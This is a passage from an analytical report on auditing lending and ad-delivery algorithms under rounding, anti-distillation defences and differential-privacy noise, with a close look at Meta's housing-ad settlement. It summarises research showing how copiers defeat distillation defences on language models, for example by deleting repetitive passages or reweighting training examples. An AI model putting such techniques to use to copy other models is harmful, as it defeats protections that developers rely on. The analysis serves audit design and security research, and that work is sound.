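An auditor can detect small differences despite rounding by testing many different pairs of applications. Suppose a model scores applicants 0.005 lower when their postcode changes, and the lender rounds scores to the nearest tenth. Most pairs that differ only in postcode then get the same rounded score, and repeating a pair doesn't help because rounding isn't random. But if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two scores round differently in about one pair in 20, so 32 different pairs give an 80% chance of seeing a difference. If the lender returns only approvals and rejections, the decisions differ in about one pair in 200, and the auditor needs about 320 pairs for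 the same chance.

Many defences against copying are harder to correct for because they distort selected answers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes one that perturbs answers to queries near the decision boundary, where paired profiles are most likely to get different decisions. Another, *prediction poisoning*, adds errors chosen to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. These errors need not average to zero, so sending more queries may not remove them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists defences aimed at queries unlike the model's normal data, which could include an auditor's invented profiles.

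The company may also distort answers only for users it suspects of copying its model. *Caliber* (2026) describes output-perturbation defences as giving suspects plausible but corrupted scores. An auditor could easily come under suspicion, because a paired-profile audit involves large volumes of queries in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) names both as hallmarks of copying. The auditor would then be measuring a service that ordinary customers never receive, and could not tell this from the scores.

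Some defences do not change the answers. *Let Them Steal* also describes a scheme that makes each user do some computation before getting an answer, with the amount calibrated so that copying the model takes a lot of computation. An auditor would have to do the extra computation but would get exact answers.

### How well defences against copying work

Training one model on another's answers is called *distillation*. Developers often do it legitimately with their own models, but competitors do it too. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, far fewer than the 5,000 decisions per group in the earlier example of an audit with a query budget. A limit on queries per account could therefore stop an honest auditor with one account before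 it stopped a copier with thousands.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a well-known defence for language models. Each time the model chooses a token, the method raises the probability of tokens that would make a student model worse, which it estimates with a small stand-in for the student. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, report that at usable settings it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% but also reduced the original model's accuracy by 20%, a large loss for legitimate users. If the company applies the method to everyone, an auditor who records the worse answers is measuring the service correctly.

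Two papers from 2026 found that the protection is weaker than this suggests. The defended answers often contain repetitive passages. When Libon and colleagues deleted these before training, the student's accuracy rose well above the originally reported figure. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) had the student give more weight to the examples that helped it most. One unhelpful example mostly repeated the word "raiding". With this reweighting, students trained on answers protected by the best existing defences scored roughly 50% higher than in ordinary tests. The attack needs no extra queries, so a more determined copier could do at least as well.

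Newer defences are designed to be harder to remove or notice. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of the reasoning, and student models trained on the text still did badly after an older paraphrasing program had rewritten it. The paper treats rewriting by a modern language model as a separate, stronger attack. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) considered detectability when designing their defence in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. If copiers can't recognize the altered text, auditors probably can't either and would need the company to disclose the change.

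The leading companies' published defences rely heavily on withholding information and detecting suspicious users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that companies typically hide a model's full reasoning. Libon and colleagues add that many providers have restricted access to token probabilities because copiers can exploit them. They also cite leaked source code showing that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code summarized some of the model's reasoning and silently inserted fabricated tool descriptions into the model's instructions. Such insertions could change the answers an auditor gets even if the model has not changed.

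The companies report large improvements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that copiers now harvest around 90 to 99% less data. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), attributes this to limits on access to Claude's reasoning. OpenAI described its own layered defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). According to O'Shei's summary of the results in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure how much reasoning copiers obtain, not how good a copy they can build. Allouah and colleagues found that students trained on summaries from commercial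 models still gained some capability, although OpenAI's students learned more from exact reasoning.

Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't affect an audit that only counts approvals, but it matters when the auditor wants to know how the model reached a decision or whether an agent has started to ignore its instructions. O'Shei objects that reasoning, though not always reliable, often contains the first sign of such a problem.

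Blocking can also distort an audit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, and that users may have to pay for blocked requests. At that rate, an audit of 5,000 requests would lose at most about five. The rate for audits could be much higher, because audit prompts resemble those used to copy a model. If the classifier blocks more prompts about one group than another, comparing the remaining answers gives a biased result.

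### Whether these defences carry a guarantee

Randomized smoothing has a guarantee comparable to differential privacy, since it covers every possible change within the radius, whatever the attacker knows. The defences against copying described here have no such guarantee. They have been tested only against particular copiers, and Libon and colleagues warn that without a stated threat model, an external auditor can't know whether a defence would survive a stronger copier. They propose stating how many queries the copier can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the service lets it see and control. According to *Caliber*, the effect of a given amount of perturbation also varies with the model's architecture, so developers have to tune the amount for each model.

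Allouah and colleagues set a formal limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the defended and the original model, averaged over prompts. This limits how much the defence distorts the answers, but not how much a copier learns. It could still help an auditor, because if the divergence is at most 0.02 per answer, the probability of any given kind of answer shifts by at most ten percentage points on average. But that average is over the company's chosen mix of prompts, and the distortion on the auditor's prompts could be larger.

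Differential privacy would not prevent copying, because a copier wants the model's general behaviour rather than any one person's record. Local noise makes approval rates harder to learn by about the same amount for a copier and an auditor, but the copier can spread millions of queries over thousands of accounts.

### Exempting auditors

With randomized smoothing, a company can give an auditor the classifier, the noise level and the vote shares without weakening the certificate, because the proof doesn't rely on keeping them secret. (The company should still keep future noise draws secret, since someone who knew them could look for inputs on which the sampled vote goes wrong.)

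Exempting auditors from defences against copying carries more risk. Anthropic found that copiers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and has tightened verification for all three. A general exemption for anyone who claims to be a researcher would probably attract copiers too. A named auditor with a fixed number of queries poses a much smaller risk. A limit of 5,000 queries, for example, would be about 3% of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, the smallest of the three copying campaigns.

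Even a few thousand answers can be valuable if they contain full reasoning, though. Libon and colleagues trained their student models on answers to only 5,231 school mathematics problems. An exemption is therefore safer if it covers only the outputs the audit needs. To compare approval rates, an auditor needs unaltered decisions, and perhaps scores, but not the model's reasoning.

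## Measuring bias between groups through privacy noise

An auditor who receives only noisy totals can still compare how a system treats two groups. The most detailed design for such an audit concerns social media platforms, which decide who sees a job ad partly by a *relevance score*, a prediction of how likely each user is to respond. Platforms have a reason to withhold these scores, since a high score for an ad about disability support suggests that the user is disabled. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) recommended that platforms replace their ad-hoc privacy measures with methods such as differential privacy, because researchers can calculate how it affects their statistics. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed an audit of this kind in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2023) and calculated how many people it needs, but they did not test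 it on a real platform.

### The audit step by step

1. The auditor recruits volunteers who state their group, such as their sex or race, and whether they qualify for the advertised job. The auditor then uploads the ad and a separate list of people for each group.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each person. It holds temporary factors, such as the time of day, constant for everyone.
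3. For each group, the platform counts how many people received each score. It adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every count and returns the noisy counts.
4. The auditor divides each noisy count by the number of people in the group and compares the resulting shares.

Each person appears in only one count, so the whole table is ε-differentially private.

The audit tests for *equality of opportunity*, which here means that qualified people in every group are equally likely to receive each score. The platform passes if the share of qualified people in each score bin differs by at most a tolerance g between any two groups. If 22% of qualified men and 15% of qualified women get the top score, the gap is seven points, and the platform fails if g is five points.

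### Deriving the sample sizes

Without noise, the only error is sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, the share measured in a sample of n people is off by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). With |A| groups and |Y| score bins, the auditor has to estimate |A||Y| shares, so the probability that at least one of them is off by more than t is at most 2|A||Y|e^(−2nt²). A gap compares two shares, so setting t = g/2 makes every measured gap correct to within g. If the auditor accepts a failure probability of β, each group needs

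n ≥ (2/g²) ln(2|A||Y|/β)

With noise, each share has a second source of error, the Laplace noise divided by n. The proof splits the permitted error t in half. Sampling error exceeds t/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nt²/2), and the noise exceeds t/2 with probability e^(−ntε/2). If ε is greater than t, which is g/2, the second probability is smaller than e^(−nt²/2). The two then add up to at most 3e^(−nt²/2) for each share, and the requirement becomes

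n ≥ (8/g²) ln(3|A||Y|/β)

For two groups, ten score bins and g = β = 0.05, the auditor needs about 5,350 qualified people per group without noise and 22,700 with it. The ratio is 4.2. Imana and colleagues report a factor of about 4 for typical audits and prove that it never exceeds 6.34. (It would reach 6.34 only with one group, one bin and a failure probability of 100%, so the upper limit has no practical importance.)

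A platform can pass the audit with a true gap larger than the measured one. Every measured gap is correct to within g, so if g is five points, a platform that passes with a measured gap of five points could have a true gap of up to ten.

The choice of bins also affects whether an audit detects bias. Imana and colleagues give an example with 100 possible scores and a tolerance of 20 points, which takes 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it. But suppose every qualified man scores between 51 and 100 and every qualified woman between 1 and 50, spread evenly. With one bin per score, no bin contains more than 2% of either group, so the largest gap is two points and the platform passes despite its extreme bias. With ten bins, the gaps are 20 points and the platform fails a five-point tolerance. The auditor can avoid the problem by comparing the share of each group that scores above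 each value, which the paper suggests for continuous scores. In this example, the gap in the share scoring above 50 is 100 points. Adding up noisy counts uses no extra privacy budget, and at ε = 1 the sum of 50 of them is typically off by about ten people.

### Where the factor of four comes from

The factor of four comes almost entirely from the way the proof splits the error, rather than from the noise itself. The proof reserves half of the permitted error for noise, however little noise there is, so sampling error has to fit into the other half. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many people. The formula with noise doesn't contain ε, so it gives 22,700 people at ε = 0.1, at ε = 1 and even at ε = 1,000, where there is practically no noise.

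At ε = 1, the noise uses up much less than half of the permitted error, which is 2.5 percentage points for each share. The chance that any of the 20 noise terms exceeds six people is about 5%, and six people out of 5,350 is 0.11 percentage points.

A better split gives the noise only what it needs. If s is the part of t set aside for noise, the condition is

|A||Y| (2e^(−2n(t−s)²) + e^(−nsε)) ≤ β

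and the auditor can choose the s that makes n smallest. For the same example, this gives:

| ε per audit | People per group, best split | People per group, equal split | Audits within a total ε of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5,350 | 5,350 | No limit |
| 1 | 6,100 | 22,700 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10,600 | 22,700 | 10 |
| 0.025 | 21,900 | 22,700 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 41,400 | Formula does not apply | 100 |

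Noise therefore raises the required sample by 14% at ε = 1 and doubles it at ε = 0.1. A factor of four is about right only at ε = 0.025, the edge of the range the theorem covers. For a single audit with a moderate ε, the paper's claim that privacy need not prevent auditing has more support than it appears to from the paper's own numbers. The claim also fits the earlier finding that central noise has little effect when the groups are large.

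Even the figure without noise is conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for shares near 50%, where sampling error is largest. If the scores are spread evenly over ten bins, a normal approximation gives about 1,300 people per group, both without noise and at ε = 1.

### Many audits on one budget

The last column of the table applies when the same volunteers take part in every audit and the platform limits their total privacy loss to ε = 1. With 40 audits, each has ε = 0.025 and needs about four times as many people as an audit without noise. With 100 audits, each needs nearly eight times as many. The auditor can avoid this increase by recruiting new volunteers for each audit, since privacy losses add up per person. Tighter accounting of the total privacy loss also reduces the number of people needed when there are many audits.

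More audits also mean more chances of error. If each of 40 audits has a 5% chance of failure, the auditor should expect up to two failures. Keeping the chance of any failure at 5% requires β = 0.00125 per audit. Each audit then needs 8,300 people per group without noise and about 34,000 at ε = 0.025. If several auditors share the privacy budget, somebody has to decide who can use it, because one auditor's unimportant questions leave less for everyone else.

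### Honest platforms and random samples

Whatever the sample size, the audit depends on the platform honestly running the algorithm it really uses, adding the promised noise and returning accurate counts. Imana and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but they argue that cheating under a legal mandate would be expensive, as it was for Volkswagen when it broke emissions rules, and that platforms also want to avoid embarrassing mistakes. They compare the audit to corporate accounting, which is useful even though some companies commit fraud.

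The Volkswagen example also shows how a company can evade an audit. For years, its cars recognized the official test and ran more cleanly during it. A platform could recognize the job-ad audit much more easily, because the auditor uploads a list of the people involved, already sorted by group. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies a company whose deployed model has to match its audited answers only for the people in the audit and can give any answers for everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) likewise treats the standard threshold test as vulnerable to manipulation, since the auditor sees neither the model nor its code.

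The volunteers in each group also have to be a random sample of that group's users. Relevance scores depend on past activity, and people who volunteer for audits may be unusually active. If the women who volunteer are unusually active but the men are not, the auditor could find a gap on a platform that treats men and women alike. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would not remove that gap. The auditor can control for some of these differences, but, as Imana and colleagues acknowledge, only the platform has the data to check for them.

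### Small groups

Equal noise does the most damage to small groups. At ε = 0.1, the noise on a count has a standard deviation of 14 people, whether the group has 100 members or 10,000. This table compares its effect on a share near 50% with ordinary sampling error, in percentage points:

| People in the group | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 28 |
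| 100 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

As a group grows, the error from privacy noise shrinks faster than sampling error. The two are equal when the group has 8/ε² members (8 at ε = 1, 800 at ε = 0.1 and 80,000 at ε = 0.01), and in smaller groups the noise error is larger.

An audit can end up with small groups even if the platform has a billion users. The theorem's n is the number of qualified people in the smallest group, so if one volunteer in ten is qualified, getting 22,700 qualified people per group takes 227,000 volunteers per group. An auditor who wants to know how an algorithm treats older Black women, for instance, has far fewer people to work with than one who compares women with men. Merging categories reduces the noise but can hide the unfair treatment the auditor is looking for.

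The size of the smallest group limits an audit even without privacy noise. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives a guarantee for yes/no decisions in which the auditor accepts a model if its measured gap exceeds the tolerance by no more than 2d, where d is a margin of error. A model whose true gap is within the tolerance passes, and a model that passes has a true gap of at most the tolerance plus 4d. Each of these statements fails with probability at most 4e^(−2md²), where m is the size of the smallest group. With a five-point tolerance and a 5% failure probability, a model that passes is guaranteed a true gap of at most 13 points if the smallest group has 5,350 people, and at most 31 points if it has 500. Noise at a small ε would raise these limits further, most of all for the smallest group.

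### Noise makes the largest gap look larger

The job-ad audit takes the absolute gap between groups in each bin and then uses the largest one. Random errors in a signed gap cancel out on average, but an absolute gap turns a chance difference in either direction into a positive number. Taking the largest gap makes this worse because it picks out the bin where chance produced the biggest difference.

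Suppose a platform treats two groups of 1,000 people identically, with scores spread evenly over ten bins. Without privacy noise, the largest measured gap is typically about 2.5 points, and it exceeds a five-point tolerance about 0.2% of the time. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, the typical largest gap rises to 4.5 points, and the platform fails the audit about 36% of the time. The theorem requires much larger groups, so these results don't contradict it. But an auditor who applies the same test to a smaller sample could easily accuse a fair platform of bias.

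Noise can also cause an audit to miss a gap that exceeds the tolerance. Suppose a lender approves about half of the applicants in each of two groups of 1,000, the true approval rates differ by eight percentage points, and the audit tolerates a gap of five. Sampling error alone brings the measured gap below five points about 9% of the time. With privacy noise at ε = 0.1, this happens about 15% of the time.

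If the auditor knows the noise distribution, they can correct for the inflation. Laplace noise adds 4/(ε²n²) on average to the squared gap between two approval rates, so the auditor can subtract that amount, along with the contribution of sampling error. For the largest of many gaps, the auditor can simulate a fair platform with the same group sizes and noise, and flag only gaps that such a platform would rarely produce. In the ten-bin example, a 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 7.5 points with noise and 3.8 without, so the auditor can no longer reliably detect a gap of five or six points. *P2NIA* (2025), which audits models through synthetic data, also found that estimates of the gap became less accurate as ε fell.

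### Noisy and inferred group labels

In all of these examples, the auditor knows which group each person belongs to. Often nobody has recorded this information, so auditors infer race from names and addresses. A company may also randomize the group labels to protect the people in its data. Errors in the labels mix the groups together, which usually makes them look more alike.

Suppose a share p of the people labelled Black are not Black, and a share q of the people labelled White are Black. If the approval rate is r₁ for Black applicants and r₂ for everyone else, the measured gap is

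[(1 − p)r₁ + p·r₂] − [q·r₁ + (1 − q)r₂] = (1 − p − q)(r₁ − r₂)

With p = q = 10%, a ten-point gap appears as eight points. If there is no true gap, label errors of this kind don't create one.

Real error rates can be much higher. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) used a common method to infer the race of 100,000 North Carolina voters from surname and location, assigning a race whenever its estimated probability was above 50%. About half of the people labelled Black were not Black, and 14% of those labelled White were Black. By the formula above, a ten-point gap would shrink to about 3.5 points.

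They then simulated an audit that shows two ads to the same audience and compares the share of Black people among those who see each one. Suppose the platform shows one ad to Black users 20% less often than it should and to everyone else 20% more often, and delivers the other ad evenly. With correct labels, the difference between the two shares is ten points. With the inferred labels, it is about 3.3. When the audience had 10,000 people, of whom about 650 saw each ad, the usual test missed the bias whenever this percentage was between 8% and 26%. The range was narrower with larger audiences or a stricter rule for assigning race. (A stricter rule excludes people whose names and addresses give only weak evidence, so the auditor has to start with a larger pool.)

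An auditor can correct for labelling errors by estimating their rates on a dataset where people have stated their race, ideally from the same population as the audience. The numbers of people labelled Black and White who saw an ad then give two equations, which the auditor can solve for the overall delivery rate and the platform's bias. The auditor uses these to estimate how many Black and White people actually saw the ad. In the simulations, the corrected test detected the bias that the uncorrected test had missed.

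This result is weak evidence about false alarms, though, because the simulations used expected numbers instead of random draws. Imana and colleagues also put the corrected counts into the ordinary test as if they had observed them directly. As with randomized response, the correction magnifies chance differences, here by a factor of about 2.5. Unless the auditor widens the standard error to match, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about a quarter of fair platforms.

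Label errors can also make a gap look larger. The formula assumes that mislabelled people get the same outcomes as others in their true group. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes understated and sometimes overstated disparities. For an example of overstatement, suppose a lender approves 60% of White applicants, 60% of Black applicants in mixed neighbourhoods and 40% in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If half of the Black applicants live in each kind of neighbourhood, the true gap is ten points. A method that labels people Black only if they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods would show a gap of 20 points.

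Randomized labels avoid this problem because the company flips them without regard to the outcome. They are also easier to correct, since ε determines how often a label is wrong. But they shrink the measured gap more when one group is small. Randomized response at ε = 1 flips 27% of labels. If the two groups are the same size, the measured gap is 46% of the true one, the same factor as when the company randomizes the decisions. If one group makes up 10% of the population, 77% of the people labelled as its members belong to the majority, and a ten-point gap appears as 1.9 points.

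### Bias reports can reveal a person's race

An exact report on bias can reveal which group a person belongs to, even if it names nobody. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) studies lenders whose model developers are not allowed to see applicants' race. A separate compliance team has that data and tells the developers the gap in approval rates between groups for each model they submit. The same problem arises when an outside auditor holds the data and reports the gap to the company.

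The developers can learn one person's race with a single query by submitting a model that approves only that person. The gap, measured as the majority's approval rate minus the minority's, is positive if the person belongs to the majority and negative otherwise. Such a model would look suspicious, but the developers can get the same information by comparing the gaps of two realistic models that differ only in their decision about that person. With as many suitably different models as there are people, they can solve a system of linear equations to find everyone's race.

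Identifying who belongs to a minority takes fewer queries if the minority is small. Hamman and colleagues used *compressed sensing*, a technique that uses relatively few measurements to recover a list of numbers that are mostly zero. The number of queries it needs grows in proportion to N₀·log(n/N₀), where N₀ is the size of the minority and n is the total number of people. They tested it on a standard income dataset in which about 10% of people were Black. Starting from one model, they made others by adding small random changes to its scores. These models were about 86% accurate on average, so none would have looked unusual. Forty queries revealed the race of all 100 people in the test set, and 400 queries did the same for 1,000 people.

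Laplace noise added to each reported gap has to be very large, because the privacy guarantee must cover every possible dataset. If a minority had only two members, relabelling one of them could change the gap by more than 50 points, and the noise must be large enough to hide that change even if the real minority has thousands of members. Reducing the noise to suit the real dataset would make the amount of noise depend on the private labels, which could reveal information about them.

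*Smooth sensitivity* is a compromise. It considers how far one label could move the gap in the real dataset and in every other possible one, but gives less weight to datasets that differ from the real one in more labels. Hamman and colleagues' method, *Attribute-Conceal*, applies this to m queries with a minority of N₀ and a majority of N₁ people. The smooth sensitivity is the larger of

m/(N₁ + 1) + m/N₀ and e^(−ε(N₀−2)/(6m)) · (m/(n − 1) + m/2)

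The first expression describes the real dataset, and the second describes one whose minority has shrunk to two people. The compliance team draws its noise from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and sets the scale to the larger of the two values multiplied by 6/ε.

Hamman and colleagues report an average error of 1.2 percentage points with 100 people, 40 queries and ε = 10, compared with 24 points for Laplace noise. The developers' guesses about race were right 49% of the time, averaged over the two groups, which is no better than chance.

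These errors are far too small to fit the theorem. With 25 queries, ε = 5 and a minority of about ten people, the formula gives a noise scale of about 12. Half of the answers should then be wrong by more than 1,200 percentage points, although a gap can't exceed 100. The paper reports an average error of 1.1 points. The experiments may have used much less noise than the formula requires, in which case the guarantee would not apply. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that the method can protect ten people and still answer dozens of questions accurately.

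The theorem does give useful accuracy for a single query and a larger minority. With 1,000 people in the minority, 9,000 in the majority and ε = 1, half of the answers would be within 0.7 points of the truth, while Laplace noise added to the gap would have a scale of about 50 points. But the compliance team could do better by releasing two noisy counts, one of approved minority members and one of rejected ones. Changing one person's label changes only one of these counts, and only by one, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough for both. The developers already know the totals for everyone, so they can calculate the gap from the noisy counts with a typical error of about 0.1 points.

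Noisy counts are still too inaccurate for the small test set. Forty queries with a total ε of 5 leave 0.125 for each, and the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 11 people, which is more than the entire minority group of ten. A compliance team with so few minority members has to limit the number of models it tests or find more people.

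## The noisy compliance reports in Meta's housing-ad settlement

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has already undergone an audit similar to the job-ad audit described above. Starting in January 2023, it had to show an outside reviewer every four months that its housing ads reached men and women, and people of different races, in roughly the right proportions. The figures on race contained privacy noise.

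### The settlement and its targets

The US Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, alleging that its algorithms for delivering housing ads relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. The court approved a settlement six days later. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied liability, paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and promised to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to bring the demographic mix of people who see a housing ad closer to that of the people who could have seen it.

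*Variance* here does not have its usual statistical meaning. Each ad has an *eligible audience*, the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta works out each group's share of all the ads this audience saw, compares it with the group's share of the housing ad's own impressions (the times it appeared on someone's screen), and calculates

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

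where the sum runs over the groups. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½(10% + 10%) = 10%. One impression in ten would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. (This is the total variation distance from the section on sample sizes.)

There are four groups for race. Suppose the eligible shares are 55% White, 20% Hispanic, 15% African American and 10% other, and the delivered shares are 63%, 18%, 11% and 8%. The variance is 8%, so the ad meets a 10% threshold but not a 5% one.

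The settlement sets targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is below a threshold. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets that rose in three stages. By the end of 2023, variance by sex had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and at most 5% for 84.5% of them. For variance by estimated race, the corresponding targets were 81.0% and 61.0%. The targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower.

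*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the VRS pursues these targets. Whenever Meta has a chance to show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person and bids on the advertisers' behalf. While a housing ad runs, the VRS repeatedly measures the ad's variance, and a machine-learning model then raises or lowers the ad's bid for each potential viewer. The model uses the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer, but doesn't receive anyone's race or sex.

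### What the reviewer received

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer, the Justice Department agreed, and Meta paid the fees. For each ad with at least 300 impressions, Guidehouse received a scrambled ID, start and end dates, the eligible and delivered impressions for each group, and the variance Meta had calculated. It then put the impressions into the same formula Meta had used. The coverage figures in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report in the series, matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point on all eight measures.

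That agreement is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but very little evidence that the reported impression counts were accurate. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and had no access to Meta's internal data, so it could do little to check the counts.

Besides repeating the arithmetic, Guidehouse tested Meta's system with synthetic data because it could not get records of individual users. It invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads, had Meta process them, and compared Meta's sampling, race estimates and noise with its own calculations. The test would have caught many programming errors, but it could not show that Meta processed its real ads in the same way, since Meta knew which data were synthetic.

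Meta met every published target. These are the results for estimated race, where the margins were narrowest, for ads with at least 300 impressions:

| Period | Ads with variance up to 10% (target) | Ads with variance up to 5% (target) |
|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 75.6% (69.7%) | 52.1% (48.5%) |
| May–August 2023 | 80.1% (74.0%) | 57.6% (52.6%) |
| September–December 2023 | 81.3% (80.1%) | 58.8% (56.8%) |
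| January–April 2024 | 81.4% (80.1%) | 59.5% (56.8%) |
| May–August 2024 | 83.8% (80.1%) | 64.0% (56.8%) |

In the third period, Guidehouse found a margin of only 1.2 percentage points at the 10% threshold, so it is fair to ask whether noise could have turned a failure into a pass.

### Noise in two places

According to Imana and colleagues, after every k impressions Meta adds noise to each group's count, and the VRS uses only these noisy counts to adjust its bids. Meta also adds noise to the counts of delivered impressions it reports to the reviewer. Guidehouse's reports describe noise only in the counts by estimated race, so the counts by sex that Guidehouse received may have been exact.

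The noise in the compliance data is only reporting noise, but the noise in the bidding system is decision noise, which can change who sees an ad. If a noisy count overstates how many Black users an ad has reached, the VRS may stop correcting too early, and fewer Black users see the ad. An outsider who measures that shortfall has measured a real effect, and Meta can't explain it away by pointing to the noise.

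Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not share k or ε in its documentation or with the auditor, Guidehouse. But Guidehouse writes in its fifth report that an agreement of January 6, 2023 between Meta and the Justice Department defines the noise parameters, and it cites that agreement throughout. Guidehouse therefore probably knew ε, though the parameters in the agreement may not include k. Guidehouse does not repeat the values, and the public letter to the court doesn't contain them, so other researchers and the people the settlement was meant to protect have had to interpret the results without them.

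### Why ε matters for a 300-impression ad

Meta's actual noise is not public, so these figures are only illustrative. If each person contributes one impression and Meta adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to one group's count in an ad with 300 impressions, the noise in that group's share has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points at ε = 1 and 4.7 points at ε = 0.1, compared with the stricter variance threshold of 5%.

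Suppose an ad's 300 impressions are split between two groups, and the second count is calculated by subtracting the first from 300. At ε = 1, an ad with a true variance of 8% would appear to meet the 5% threshold less than 0.01% of the time. At ε = 0.1, it would do so 19% of the time, and an ad with a true variance of 2% would appear to miss the threshold 26% of the time. A reported pass is therefore strong evidence of a true pass when ε is 1, but rather weak evidence when ε is 0.1. The problem mostly disappears for big ads, because with 100,000 impressions the standard deviation is about 0.01 points even at ε = 0.1.

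Knowing ε would not be quite enough to calculate the noise, because the protection could cover one impression or everything one user saw. If a user can contribute up to five impressions and Meta protects all of them, it needs five times as much noise for the same ε. Guidehouse's description also suggests that Meta adds noise to each day's counts separately. If so, an ad that collects its 300 impressions over ten days has noise added ten times, and at ε = 1 the standard deviation rises from 0.5 points to 1.5.

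The interval k matters in a similar way for the counts that steer delivery. Suppose the VRS keeps a running total by adding up noisy counts of separate batches. At ε = 0.1, after 1,000 impressions, the error in a group's share has a standard deviation of 4.5 points with batches of 100, and 14 points with batches of 10. More frequent measurement lets the system react sooner, but to worse information. (Better ways of keeping a private running total exist, and Meta may use one.)

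### What the tests with synthetic ads showed

Guidehouse had Meta process the same synthetic ads 30 times, with fresh noise each time, and compared the results with its own noise-free calculation. The noise greatly changed the results for some individual ads. In Guidehouse's first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the runs. In the fifth report, the widest range was 3.1% to 14.1%. Each of these ads met both thresholds in one run and missed both in another, although its delivery had not changed.

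Coverage was much more stable because random errors across thousands of ads largely cancel out. In the fifth report, coverage at the 5% threshold stayed between 53.9% and 54.3% in all 30 runs.

But stable results can still be biased, as in the first report. Without noise, 54.2% of the synthetic ads had a variance of at most 5%. With noise, that share averaged 32.9% across Meta's runs and never exceeded 35.0%. Meta said this happened because noise tends to raise the variance of an ad whose delivery closely matches its eligible audience, which is the inflation of absolute gaps described in the previous section. By this argument, the noise makes Meta look worse, so a passing result can be trusted.

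Meta supported this by adding noise 100 times to both synthetic and real ads, and found that variance rose on average. Oddly, Meta started from figures that already contained noise, treated them as the truth and added more. Noise inflates small variances more than large ones, and the first round of noise had already inflated the variances, so the test probably understated the effect. This flaw doesn't weaken Meta's argument about the average.

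However, Guidehouse found two cases in which the argument fails. If more ads are just outside the compliance threshold than just inside it, random errors can push more ads into compliance than out of it. Coverage can also rise when many ads have low counts in some group, because Meta replaces any negative noisy count with zero. Suppose a group makes up 5% of an ad's eligible audience and receives none of its 300 impressions. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, the report would show an average of five impressions for the group, so a shortfall of five percentage points would look like one of about 3.3.

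Guidehouse accepted setting negative counts to zero, since an ad can't have a negative number of impressions and other work on differential privacy recommends it. Facebook had left negative counts in its table of web links for researchers. In the compliance reports, setting them to zero can favour the company under review, so it would have been better to give the reviewer the counts with the negative values left in.

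In the fifth report's synthetic data, the noise raised coverage by 0.58 points at the 5% threshold and 0.56 points at the 10% threshold. The narrowest margin for estimated race in the table is about twice as large, at 1.2 points, and the margins in the fifth period were 3.7 and 7.2 points. The noise therefore probably did not affect whether Meta passed, if the synthetic ads resembled the real ones and Meta applied the same noise to both.

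Guidehouse's reasoning about the real ads has a gap, though. Guidehouse ruled out the first of its two exceptions because more ads had a variance just below each threshold than just above it. But that exception concerns variances before noise was added, and Guidehouse could see them only afterwards. Small noise would hardly matter, but large noise could have hidden a different original pattern, and a reader who doesn't know ε can't tell how large the noise was.

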